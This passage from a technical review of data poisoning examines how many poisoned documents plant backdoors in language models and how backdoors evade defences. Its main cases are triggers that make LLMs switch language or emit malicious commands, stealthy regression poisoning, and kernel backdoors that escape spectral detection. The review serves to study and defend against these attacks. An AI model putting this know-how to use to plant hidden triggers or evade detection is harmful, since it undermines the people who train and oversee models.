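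Training every model on the same text rules out differences in the data as an explanation, but it means the models differ in how much text they saw per parameter as well as in size. The smallest model had 167 tokens per parameter, far more than the Chinchilla-optimal 20, while the largest had 25. A small model that has to fit so much text into few parameters might lose a rare pattern that it would have kept with less text. Developers who enlarge their models usually add text as well, so the trend in the table may not match what happens as commercial models grow.

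Hu and colleagues also ran a few tests, with one seed each, in which the amount of training text grew with model size, at 23 to 25 tokens per parameter. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Three runs with such different results can't establish a trend. The differences could be due to chance, since results also varied between seeds in the main experiment.

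With 250 poisoned documents, the malicious-command backdoor had a 0% success rate in all five combinations of model size and trigger tested, so 250 is not a general threshold for backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that figure for a simple behaviour measured right after pre-training, whereas the malicious command is more specific and had to survive post-training. In a separate test, they found that a small amount of fine-tuning aimed at the unwanted behaviour removed most of the language-switching backdoor. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

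Post-training also makes it harder to tell why larger models were more vulnerable. Most success rates in Hu and colleagues' experiment were low straight after pre-training, because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, and the backdoor emerged only after the first stage of post-training. Larger models may have learned the association better during pre-training or, as Hu and colleagues think more likely, kept more of it afterwards. In the experiments on company preferences, however, larger models kept a smaller share of the poison's effect. Those experiments used smaller models overall, trained them on the same number of tokens per parameter at every size, and taught them a bias rather than a command.

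### Training on trillions of tokens

Developers now often train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The developers planted two harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. One switched the model's output from English to French and the other from English to German. Each used 25,600 poisoned samples, which appeared once during training.

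| Parameters | Switch to French | Switch to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Backdoors can evidently survive among trillions of clean tokens. But these models were trained on about 100 times as many poisoned documents as the 250 that worked in the earlier study, and no run used fewer, so we can't tell from them whether 250 would still be enough.

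The larger models learned the switch slightly better, but success was so close to 100% that the models could hardly differ. The amount of training text didn't grow with model size either. The trigger's reported share of each model's tokens implies about 3 trillion tokens for the smallest model, 4 trillion for the middle one and 2 trillion for the largest. Tokens per parameter fell from about 2,000 for the smallest model to about 80 for the largest, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with a fixed 100 billion tokens.

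### Damage to general quality

Halder and colleagues measured the effect of poison on general quality in the pre-training runs that motivated their solvable model. They trained five models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and inserted poison at fixed shares of the tokens, so the amount of poison grew with the amount of clean text. They then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained without poison. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed

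$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line. Its slope, a, determines how quickly the damage shrinks as poison becomes rarer, and its intercept depends on C, which sets the overall level. By the end of the training budget, both the slope and the intercept were higher for larger models.

These two changes have opposite effects when poison is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C = 1 and a = 1 for a small model, while C = 4 and a = 1.3 for a large one. At 10% poison, perplexity rises by 10% in the small model and 20% in the large one. At 1%, it rises by about 1% in both. At 0.1%, it rises by 0.1% in the small model but only 0.05% in the large one. A larger model can therefore be more sensitive to heavy poisoning but less sensitive to light poisoning.

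Halder and colleagues wanted to measure overall degradation, so they used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do. They warn that the power law may not extend to very small rates, so it can't reliably predict how a few hundred poisoned documents would affect a large model's general quality.

The slope also changes during training. It starts near 1, then falls in the smaller models and rises in the larger ones. A falling slope means that reducing the poison rate helps less and less as training goes on. Comparing model sizes early in training can therefore give a different answer from comparing them at the end.

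Halder and colleagues propose that training first settles the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, and only later in flatter ones. In a flat direction, a small push from poison can move the parameters a long way. They suggest that the smaller models behave differently because the parameters that minimize their training loss are further from those that minimize their evaluation loss. They present this account as a modelling assumption, and their runs don't establish it.

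Differences in training length also complicate the comparison between sizes. The smallest model was trained on about 64 tokens per parameter, and the 774-million-parameter model on 21. The largest was trained on 31, because its listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens is about twice what the paper's formula gives. Since sensitivity changes as training continues, some of the difference between the largest model and the others may come from its longer training.

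### Why these runs don't test Hoang's threshold

Hoang's theorem concerns training with the geometric median or the clipped mean, and none of these experiments used either. Hu and colleagues and Halder and colleagues trained with AdamW, a standard refinement of gradient descent, and used gradient clipping, which normally shortens the average gradient of a whole batch. The clipped mean instead shortens each example's gradient before averaging.

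The attackers' goals also differ. Hoang's attacker wants training to end at one particular setting of all the parameters. An attacker planting a backdoor wants a single behaviour, which many settings can produce, and one trying to lower general quality will accept almost any worse model.

The backdoors also worked in models far smaller than Hoang's threshold. His informal extension to neural networks puts that threshold at roughly dH²/P² parameters, where d is the number of possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, the threshold is about 4 × 10¹⁶ parameters, some three million times the size of the 13-billion-parameter model. Even at the 0.1% poison rate that Hu and colleagues used, it is about 100 billion parameters, or 25 times the size of their largest model. This doesn't contradict Hoang, who only gives conditions under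 which a harder attack must succeed, so an easier attack may still work in smaller models.

The two kinds of attack also respond differently to growth. Between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, parameters and text both grew about 22-fold while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 250. Hoang's threshold would rise about 470-fold, leaving his attacker much further from success, yet the 250 documents still planted the gibberish backdoor. To test the threshold, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with a robust aggregation rule and a fixed poison rate, and measure how close poisoners could bring the parameters to a target chosen in advance.

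## Can dimension reduction restore robustness, and at what cost?

Hoang proposes training on fewer features when a model has too many parameters. A projection shortens each feature vector from D numbers to d, so a linear model trained on the result has only d parameters. The attacker still writes P examples, but each now has only d dimensions, which reduces the attack surface.

Dropping features also costs the designer information. Unpoisoned labels still depend on the dropped features, and because the model isn't trained on those features, their contribution acts as noise in the labels. If the features are independent and have variance 1, the variance of this noise is the sum of the squared weights on the dropped features.

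Both effects enter the earlier estimate of how many poisons it takes to make α stationary under the geometric median. Let β_d be the true model with the dropped weights set to zero. The condition becomes

$$P^2\gtrsim H+\frac{2H^2}{\pi d}\,s,\qquad s=\frac{\|\alpha-\beta_d\|^2}{\|\alpha-\beta_d\|^2+\|\beta-\beta_d\|^2}.$$

This extends the earlier calculation and is not a result of Hoang's. If the attacker wants α = 0, which means a model that ignores its inputs, then s is the share of the squared signal that the designer kept.

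With a million honest points and 10,000 features, that attacker needs about 8,000 poisons. Keeping 1,000 features at random doesn't change the number of poisons needed, because s and d both fall tenfold. If the 1,000 features carry 77% of the squared signal, the attacker needs about 22,000 poisons. Projection therefore protects against this attack only when the kept features carry more than their proportional share of the squared signal. For a very distant target, s is close to 1 whichever features remain, and the attacker needs about 25,000 poisons.

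### Hoang's synthetic experiments

Hoang tested projection on simulated data with 5,000 honest points. Each point had 5,000 independent Gaussian features for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The i-th true weight was i^(−1/2), so the first features mattered most, and the projection kept the first d. Hoang trained the models with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, which his theorem doesn't cover. In the untargeted attack, each poisoner submitted the gradient 1000(β_d − α) at every step, which pushes the model directly away from the true weights. Hoang averaged the results over ten random datasets.

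In every setting, the error first fell as d increased and then rose, eventually above the error of a model with all weights at zero. The best d was smaller with more poisons. Two poisons among 5,002 points badly damaged linear regression with the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median was more robust, but less than 1% poison still seriously harmed logistic regression at d = 1,000.

Hoang's main text gives the error of a reduced linear model as ‖β‖² + ‖α − β_d‖². This looks like a misprint, because even a perfect full-size model would then have an error of ‖β‖². The appendix proves that the error is ‖α − β‖² plus any noise in the labels. Splitting that into kept and dropped features gives

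$$\|\beta-\beta_d\|^2+\|\alpha-\beta_d\|^2.$$

The first term is the error from projection. The 5,000 squared weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and they add up to 9.09. The first 500 add up to 6.79, so dropping the rest loses 25% of the squared signal. The table also gives the approximate error of ordinary least squares on 5,000 unpoisoned points, which includes the error from estimating the kept weights.

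| Features kept | κ after projection | Squared signal lost | Error without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 51% | 4.6 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 25% | 2.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.4 |
| 4,500 | 0.9 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

The loss of signal depends heavily on how fast the weights fall. Keeping 500 features would lose 0.1% of the squared signal if the i-th weight were 1/i, but 90% if all the weights were equal.

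With the trimmed mean, keeping one more feature recovers that feature's squared weight but adds another biased coordinate. By a rough estimate, the bias in each coordinate at 1% poison is about 4% of the typical prediction error. By the same estimate, the best d is around 140, which loses 39% of the squared signal. At 2% poison, the best d is around 40, which loses 53%. Hoang conjectures that the best d is closely connected to the ratio H/P, which is 100 at 1% poison and 50 at 2%.

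### Why two poisons did so much harm

With two poisons, the theorem's threshold is about a billion parameters, so the theorem doesn't explain the damage at 5,000. The most likely cause is that linear regression had exactly as many features as honest points. This puts the right-hand end of Hoang's curve at the interpolation threshold, where small errors in the gradient can cause large errors in the model.

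A bias in the gradient moves the trained model furthest along the direction in which the training data vary least. The displacement is at most about twice the bias at d = 500, but it can be 12 times the bias at d = 2,500, 380 times at d = 4,500 and tens of millions of times at d = 5,000, although training would have to run for a very long time to move the model that far.

The trimmed mean discards the two largest and two smallest values in each coordinate. The poisoned values are usually at one extreme, so the rule also discards two honest values at the other. This biases each coordinate by an estimated 0.27% of the typical prediction error, or about 19% over 5,000 coordinates combined. With plentiful data and noise-free labels, the honest gradients would overcome this bias and return the model to β. At D = H, however, they are weaker than the bias in roughly one direction in ten.

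A run with 50,000 honest points and 20 poisons would test this explanation. It would lower κ to 0.1 without changing the number of features or the poison rate, and the estimate predicts that training would then recover the true model. Hoang kept H at 5,000. His logistic regressions ended at κ = 0.2, further from the threshold, but they overfitted even without poison, so the attack did not cause all of their rise in error.

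The simulated attacker is also stronger than someone who contributes data once. The malicious gradient always pushes the model away from β_d, and the push grows with distance. No fixed set of examples can reproduce that push throughout training, because the squared error of a fixed example always curves upwards. Hoang reports that training converged, so for linear regression an attacker could build fixed examples that make the final model a stationary point, but training on those examples might not lead to that model.

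For logistic regression, even an attacker who rewrites the data at every step can't always imitate the simulation. Once α points opposite to β, no example has a gradient longer than about 0.28/‖α‖ in the required direction, but the simulated gradients are more than 1,000 times as long as α.

Finally, the projection depends on knowing which features matter. Hoang made this assumption deliberately, to represent a designer who can put the most informative features first. A designer who picked 500 of the 5,000 features at random would lose about 90% of the squared signal on average, instead of 25%.

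### Digits and clothing

Hoang also trained classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits and on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Each has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels in ten classes. He drew d random vectors w₁, …, w_d and turned each image x into the features σ(w₁·x), …, σ(w_d·x), where σ is the S-shaped function from logistic regression. He trained only the final linear layer, which has 10d parameters, so increasing d enlarges the model without changing the clean data.

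Training used the trimmed mean on batches of 1,000 images, and the attacker again submitted gradients instead of images. With 60 poisons, each batch contained one malicious gradient. Validation error followed a U-shaped curve on both datasets, and large models performed very poorly even though the poison rate never exceeded 1%.

These features aren't isotropic, because they are all positive and so share a common direction. The harm from extra parameters therefore isn't limited to the theorem's idealised data. But Hoang measured error by cross-entropy, which can exaggerate the practical damage because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A classifier that is certain and right on 95% of images, but gives the correct class a probability of 10⁻²⁰ on the rest, scores about 2.3, the same as one that gives all ten classes equal probability on every image.

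### Choosing directions from poisoned data

The usual way to choose a projection is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the d directions in which the training data vary most. Regression on those directions is called principal component regression. PCA doesn't use the labels, so an attacker who can change only labels can't affect the choice of directions. Partial least squares, an alternative that also takes into account how features vary with the label, lacks this protection.

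PCA works well against an attack that exploits directions no training example uses. *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (Huang, Hogg and Villar, 2020) proves that one poisoned point can do unlimited damage to ordinary least squares when parameters outnumber data points. The attacker can copy an honest example, move it by 0.001 in an unused direction, and raise its label by 1. To fit both examples, the model needs a weight of 1,000 in that direction. Limiting the size of features and labels doesn't prevent this, although it does protect a model with plentiful data from a single poisoned point.

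PCA discards the direction the attacker used because the training data hardly vary along it. In simulations with 64 training points and 32 strong directions, Huang and colleagues found that the attack badly damaged ordinary least squares once there were more than 64 features. It had little effect on principal component regression, or on ridge regression with all features kept. However, they designed the attack against ordinary least squares and leave open how best to attack the other methods.

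An attacker can add enough variance to a bad direction that PCA keeps it. Huang and colleagues argue that a single point would have to be an obvious outlier to do this, because its length would have to grow with the size of the dataset. The length doesn't have to grow if poisons make up a fixed share ε of the data. If they all have length L and point the same way, they add a variance of εL² in that direction. Suppose honest data have variance 1 in each of 50 directions and almost none elsewhere, so that a typical honest example has a length of about 7. At 2% poison, poisons of that length are enough to give a bad direction a variance of 1.

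PCA keeps high-variance directions, whereas spectral filtering treats unusually high variance as a sign of poison. A designer who uses both should therefore filter first.

Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, worked out the best attack on PCA for someone who can alter the whole dataset slightly. The data's singular values measure the total spread along each principal direction. If the last direction that PCA keeps has a singular value of 10 and the first one it drops has 6, the attacker can change both to 8. The two directions are then tied, and a slightly larger change makes PCA keep the wrong one. The total change needed to reach the tie, measured as the square root of the sum of squared alterations, is the gap between the two values divided by √2, or about 2.8 here.

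A test of the attack used four principal components to predict the octane rating of 60 gasoline samples from the intensity of light at 401 wavelengths. Prediction quality fell sharply once the attacker's budget passed that threshold. A designer should therefore choose the number of components so that the cutoff falls at a large gap between singular values, if the data have one.

Small changes to every example matter more when the kept directions depend on many features. *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that robustness to changes of at most δ per feature essentially depends only on the largest sum of absolute coordinates among the length-1 vectors in the kept subspace. For a direction spread evenly over 10,000 features, this sum is 100, so changing every feature by δ can move an example by 100δ along that direction. For a direction spread evenly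 over 25 features, the example can move by at most 5δ.

### Robust principal component regression

A safer approach is to make both the projection and the regression resistant to poison. Liu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, assume that the honest feature vectors lie close to a d-dimensional subspace. Their method first looks for the H training points that best fit any d-dimensional subspace, and projects all the data onto that subspace. It then looks for the regression with the smallest total error on its H best-fitting points, ignoring the rest.

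Without noise in the features, the first step works exactly when

$$P+M<H,$$

where M is the largest number of honest points that fit into a subspace of only d − 1 dimensions. Suppose d = 2 and 900 of 1,000 honest points lie on one line. An attacker can add 100 points in a false second direction. The true plane contains 1,000 points, but so does the false plane formed by the line and the poisons. No algorithm can then find the true plane with a probability above one half. With 99 poisons, the true plane wins.

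The defence is therefore weakest when only a few honest examples contain a real direction. If the honest points are spread more generally, M is only d − 1 and the method can tolerate almost as many poisons as honest points. For example, after a correct projection to 50 dimensions, the true model fits more points than any rival if honest points outnumber poisons by at least 50. Projection thus restores a defence that overparameterised models lose, because fit can again distinguish honest points from poisons.

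Liu and colleagues also bound the prediction error by a multiple of the noise variance in the honest labels, and the bound doesn't contain D. But the exact method searches through subsets of the data, which takes exponential time. Their practical version alternates between fitting a model and choosing the points with the smallest errors, and it may converge to a poor solution. *TRIM*, the defence in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), alternates in the same way but without the projection.

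In tests with 400 examples, 400 features and honest data of rank 10, the practical version identified every corrupted row, even when there were 150. This required the designer's estimates of the rank and the number of corrupted rows to be no lower than the true values. An older method began to fail at 20 corrupted rows. In a separate regression test, the method predicted almost as well as ordinary regression on clean data. The poisoned features came from a random subspace that shared half its dimensions with the honest one, so they weren't optimised against this defence.

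In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed attacks that balance damage against the risk of detection. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. They found that these attacks got past state-of-the-art defences, and that some defences left the model worse off than no defence at all. Trimming is vulnerable to this kind of attack because it removes the points with the largest errors, and if the poisons have small errors, those points are honest ones.

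Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that the assumptions behind several provable defences, including the low-rank assumption of Liu and colleagues, usually don't hold in practice when attackers try to avoid detection. Most defences also require the defender to know what share of the data is poisoned. Their alternative, BayesClean, doesn't require this because it rejects points according to how uncertain the model's predictions are.

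### When the attacker chooses the features

Feature selection reduces dimension by keeping only some of the original features. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked feature selection in a detector for malicious PDF files. The detector counted 114 keywords and trained on 300 files, so κ was about 0.4. They compared three forms of linear regression. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero. Ridge regression penalises squared weights and keeps nearly every feature. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

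The untargeted attack adjusted the keyword counts of each poisoned file step by step to raise the classification error. With less than 5% poison, or at most 15 files, the features LASSO chose overlapped with its choice on clean data hardly more than a random set would. Two random sets of 30 features out of 114 share about eight on average. At 20% poison, LASSO's classification error had risen from 2% to 20%.

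Xiao and colleagues conclude that methods which select few features are easier to attack. They suggest that ridge regression is more robust because it spreads its weights more evenly, so each training point has less influence on the selection. Their attack makes large changes to a few examples. The result was the opposite for small changes to every example, where directions that use few features were safer.

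The experiment is stronger evidence that poison can change which features are selected than that feature selection causes the extra errors. Ridge regression's error rose only slightly less than LASSO's, even though ridge kept more features. Xiao and colleagues didn't vary the ratio of features to training data, which they leave for future work.

Keeping the training data secret gave little protection, since the attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a separate sample of similar files. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows in theory that access to the actual training data can matter for attacks on feature selection, so the result of the PDF experiment may not hold for other tasks.

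### Random projections and sparse updates

An attacker can't influence a random projection that the designer fixes before seeing any data. But a random projection from D dimensions to d keeps only about d/D of the squared signal when the signal is spread evenly. On clean data with 50 points and 75 features, Huang and colleagues found that random projections without a penalty predicted worse than PCA. With a ridge penalty, the lowest error from random projection was similar to PCA's.

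Random projection does much less harm if honest data occupy only a few dimensions. Suppose they lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of a 10,000-dimensional space. A random projection to 100 dimensions almost certainly keeps every honest example distinct and preserves any linear pattern in the labels. It also interferes with backdoors. After the projection, a trigger that was perpendicular to all the honest data has about half of its squared length inside the honest subspace, where clean examples provide evidence against it. The attacker can still use the other half. PCA fitted to clean data would remove the whole trigger, because it would keep only the 50 dimensions that honest data occupy.

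In federated learning, participants can save bandwidth by sending only some coordinates of their updates. Whether this sparsification shrinks the attack surface depends on who chooses the coordinates. Suppose 990 honest and 10 malicious participants train a model with a million parameters, and each sends 1% of the coordinates. If the honest participants choose at random, about ten of them send any given coordinate. The malicious participants can all send the same 10,000 coordinates, where they match the honest ones in number despite being 1% of all participants.

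If the server chooses the same coordinates for everyone, the attackers remain a 1% minority in each. But if it makes a new random choice every round, all million parameters eventually change, so the finished model is no smaller. For a rule whose error is about ε√D, sending d random coordinates instead of all D reduces the error by a factor of √(D/d), but it also shortens the honest gradient by that factor, so the error is just as large relative to the gradient.

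### When low-variance directions are worth dropping

Backdoor triggers work best in directions where honest data vary least, as Flynn and colleagues proved for squared loss, and PCA drops exactly those directions. An attacker who expects this can use a stronger trigger in training, but at a price. Let v be the honest variance along the trigger, s the trigger's strength in the training data and ε the poison rate. In the simple setting of Granziol and Flynn, with plentiful data, the model's weight on the trigger is

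$$\frac{\varepsilon s}{v+\varepsilon s^2}.$$

With v = 0.01 and 1% poison, the attacker's best strength is s = 1, which gives a weight of 0.5. The second moment along the trigger is then 0.02, so a designer who keeps only directions with a second moment above 1 removes the backdoor completely. The attacker can pass this cut-off by raising s to about 10, but the weight then falls to 0.1. PCA on poisoned data therefore weakens this backdoor fivefold but doesn't rule it out.

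Dropping the same directions can also remove the pattern the model is supposed to learn. Suppose two sensors normally give almost identical readings, and a small difference between them indicates a fault. The readings vary mostly together, so PCA keeps their sum and drops their difference. This deprives the attacker of a good trigger, but it also removes the entire fault signal.

Rare features present a similar problem. A feature that equals 1 in one example in 1,000 and 0 in the others has a variance of only about 0.001. If it determines the correct answer in those cases, dropping it barely changes the average error but can make the model wrong every time the feature appears.

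A small set of trusted examples can help the designer decide how many directions to remove. The designer removes them one at a time, starting with the lowest variance, and after each removal retrains the model and measures its error on the trusted examples. As long as the error stays flat, the model didn't need the removed directions for those examples, and removing them does little harm. The trusted set has to include enough of the rare cases, or the error will stay flat even as the model loses the ability to handle them.

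## Can a large model be restrained without shrinking it?

A designer can keep every parameter and still limit how closely the model fits its training labels. Ridge regression does this by adding λ/2 times the sum of squared parameters to the average loss.

Suppose someone raises one training label by 1 and retrains the model. The prediction for that example then rises by some amount between 0 and 1. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these amounts over all N examples. For ridge regression, they equal

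$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{v_j}{v_j+\lambda},$$

where v_j is the average squared value of the training data along their j-th principal direction. Without a penalty, this sum is normally D for an underparameterised model and N for an overparameterised one. A total of N means that every prediction moves by the full change in its label, so the model memorises every false label.

Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and is trained on 10,000 examples, with v = 1 in ten directions and v = 0.01 in the other 990. A penalty of λ = 0.1 lowers the effective degrees of freedom from 1,000 to about 99 without removing any parameters. Weights in the ten strong directions keep 91% of their unpenalized size, and weights in the weak directions keep 9%.

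The penalty shrinks weights most in weak directions, where backdoor triggers work best, so it helps against them. Adding it changes the earlier formula for a trigger's weight to εs/(v + λ + εs²), where ε is the poison rate and s is the trigger's strength in training. With 1% poison and v = 0.01, the largest weight the attacker can get falls from 0.5 to 0.15. But a genuine pattern in an equally weak direction, such as the small difference between two sensors, loses 91% of its weight. The penalty also doesn't protect against false labels on ordinary-looking examples, because it shrinks the parts of a weight learned from correct and false labels by the same proportion.

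### Ridge penalties under attack

Hoang considers adding a ridge penalty of strength λ to training with a robust aggregation rule. An attacker who wants training to stop at a parameter vector α must then make the aggregated gradient equal −λα instead of zero. Hoang argues informally that the penalty makes little difference when α is much shorter than 1/λ, but can rule out targets longer than 1/λ.

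The clipped mean shows where such a limit comes from. Its output is never longer than Δ, so no α longer than Δ/λ can be stationary. (The geometric median has no fixed maximum length in linear regression, because honest gradients grow as α moves away from the true model.)

This limit constrains the designer more than the attacker. Suppose D is one million, Δ is 1, λ is 0.001, 1% of the data are poisoned, and the honest data are plentiful and isotropic. By the earlier estimate, the average clipped honest gradient is at most 0.8/√D, or 0.0008, so honest data alone can't hold the model at a length above 0.8. The poisons can contribute 0.01, enough to hold it at a length of about 9. Raising λ shortens both lengths in proportion, so a ridge penalty doesn't remove the advantage that aligned poisons have in high dimensions.

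Penalties have done better against untargeted poisoning under ordinary training. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) found that a fixed penalty is a poor choice, because one that is too strong lowers accuracy when there is no attack and one that is too weak leaves the model easy to corrupt. They instead chose the penalty by minimising the error on a small trusted dataset.

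The attacker knows the training data, the model and the trusted dataset, and repeatedly adjusts the poisoned examples to raise the error on the trusted data, while the designer adjusts the penalty to lower it. In tests on logistic regression and neural networks, the chosen penalty grew with the number of poisoned examples. The tuned models stayed accurate without an attack and lost less accuracy under one. In neural networks, the attack affected later layers more, and a separate penalty for each layer could help.

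This finding also weakens the earlier evidence against feature selection. Xiao and colleagues kept the penalty constant while they added poison to their PDF detector's training data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that keeping the penalty constant makes such models look more vulnerable than they are.

Tuning the penalty on trusted data has two limits. Trusted data normally contain no triggers, so a backdoor doesn't raise the error on them or give the designer a reason to strengthen the penalty. A penalty also doesn't stop every untargeted attack. The stealthy attacks that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed in 2026 damaged ridge regressions, which include a penalty.

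### A backdoor that leaves little trace

In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) studies backdoors in kernel ridge regression, which he uses as an exact model of very wide neural networks. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The model's prediction for an input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the results, and training uses the ordinary average loss.

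The attacker adds P almost identical examples at a point ζ, all with the false label y. If the poisons have little interaction with the honest examples and k(ζ, ζ) = 1, they change the prediction for a triggered input x₀ by

$$\Delta f=k(x_0,\zeta)\,y\,\frac{P}{N\lambda+P}.$$

With 50,000 training examples and λ = 0.001, Nλ is 50. For a triggered input identical to the poisons, 50 poisons move the prediction by half of y, and 450 move it by 90% of y. If the designer reduces λ as the dataset grows to keep Nλ at 50, the same number of poisons has the same effect in a dataset of any size.

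A defender might look for the backdoor by measuring how sharply the loss curves as an input changes. A strong trigger should show up as the direction of greatest curvature, which is the top eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. The spectral filtering discussed earlier instead examines gradients with respect to the parameters. Granziol proves that the curvature caused by the poisons is proportional to the square of the attack's strength.

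The constant of proportionality can be tiny, however. Suppose that similarity falls off with distance r as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the kernel's length scale. The curvature is then

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2,$$

where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisons. With ℓ = 1, moving the triggered input from r = 1 to r = 0.1 makes the attack 1.6 times stronger but reduces the curvature about 37-fold. The poisons produce a smooth bump in the model's output, and the top of a bump is flat. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. A linear model has no equivalent, because its output has the same slope everywhere.

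Granziol describes these backdoors as provably undetectable by spectral methods. His calculation includes only the curvature that comes from the slope of the model's output. The loss can also curve because the output itself bends, but at the top of this bump the output bends equally in every direction, so the extra curvature doesn't reveal the trigger. The result applies to tests of input curvature and doesn't rule out detection by other means.

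Granziol's experiments suggest that real networks come fairly close to this regime. He trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and compared the features of images just before the last layer. For the nine classes the attacker wanted to misclassify, the average clean image was 5.1 to 6.2 units from the centre of the target class. With the trigger, this distance fell to between 1.1 and 1.8. He didn't measure how much the remaining distance affects the theory.

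In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), the backdoor began to work at lower poison rates than were needed for the trigger to show in the top eigenvector. Looking at more eigenvectors would have helped. In one CIFAR-10 series, at 0.8% poison the trigger most closely matched the third eigenvector, at 1% the second, and at 2% the top one.

### Penalising sensitivity to the input

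Granziol's defence penalises the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in an image. In a linear model, this amounts to a stronger ridge penalty. In the kernel model, with ρ as the strength of the new penalty, the effective degrees of freedom become

$$\mathrm{df}(\rho)=\operatorname{tr}\!\left[K(K+\lambda I+\rho G)^{-1}\right].$$

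K contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples, and G measures how quickly those similarities change with the inputs. (λ here includes the factor N.) G has no negative eigenvalues, so increasing ρ can only lower the total. The model then fits its training data, including the poisoned examples, less closely.

Granziol calls the resulting trade-off between safety and performance unavoidable. But the theorem is about the fit to the training data, and a looser fit can improve accuracy on new data when the labels are noisy. The evidence that test accuracy falls comes from his experiments.

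Part of his explanation appears to be backwards. He shows that, for the bump-shaped kernel, the penalty acts like a larger length scale ℓ, and concludes that this makes the near-clone regime harder for attackers to reach. But that regime requires r to be much smaller than ℓ, so a larger ℓ makes it easier to reach. The protection has to come from the reduced capacity to fit the poisons, and any backdoor that survives could be harder to see.

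### What the protection cost on images

The main image experiments used a small L-shaped trigger. On both CIFAR datasets, a stronger penalty lowered the attack success rate but always lowered clean accuracy too. Standard data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, gave little protection alone. When it was combined with the penalty, the attacker needed a much higher poison rate.

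Granziol also tested whether longer training could recover the lost accuracy. The table gives his results with 2% poison and augmentation. He doesn't say which of the two datasets he used.

| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
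| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With 90 epochs of training, raising the penalty from 30,000 to 100,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by four points. Training for 450 epochs at the stronger penalty recovered those four points, but the backdoor also returned. The result was almost the same as for the 90-epoch run with a penalty of 30,000.

Granziol sees signs that longer training improves the trade-off, and figures elsewhere in the table give some support. Where the attack succeeded 82% of the time, the longer run was 1.4 points more accurate. But the attack succeeded at least 70% of the time in every longer run, so these figures don't justify his conclusion that this combination can make networks both highly accurate and robust.

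Shorter training helped much more when the penalty was already slowing the backdoor down. At the strongest penalty, the shorter schedule cut the attack from 71% to 7%, whereas at the weakest it cut the attack only from 88% to 82% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The shorter runs weren't just the longer ones stopped early, though, because Granziol spread the reductions in learning rate over the full length of each run.

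The penalty also worked against a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the whole image, reducing attack success more than accuracy. Granziol kept the network design fixed, so the experiments don't show whether a larger network would need a stronger penalty.

### Low-rank adaptation

Another way to restrain a model is to limit how fine-tuning can change its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA instead. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. The layer stays the same size, but fine-tuning can change its weights in at most eight directions.

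In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a low rank protects against backdoors but makes untargeted poisoning worse. The adapter's matrix B starts at zero and receives the layer's input only after matrix A has reduced it to r numbers, where r is the rank. AᵀA therefore replaces the identity matrix in the formula for how much two examples' gradients overlap. With the usual starting values, AᵀA has r eigenvalues of about 1/3, and the rest are zero. For a layer with 1,024 inputs, the eigenvalues add up to about 2.7 at rank 8, compared with 1,024 for full fine-tuning.

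LoRA confines a model's updates to a few directions, and Liang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, this reduces the information the updates can carry. They argue informally that this makes backdoors harder to learn, because the model has fewer directions available for responding differently to the same input with and without the trigger. An untargeted attacker instead wants false labels to interfere with what the model learns from honest examples, and they argue that this interference increases when gradients are confined to a few directions.

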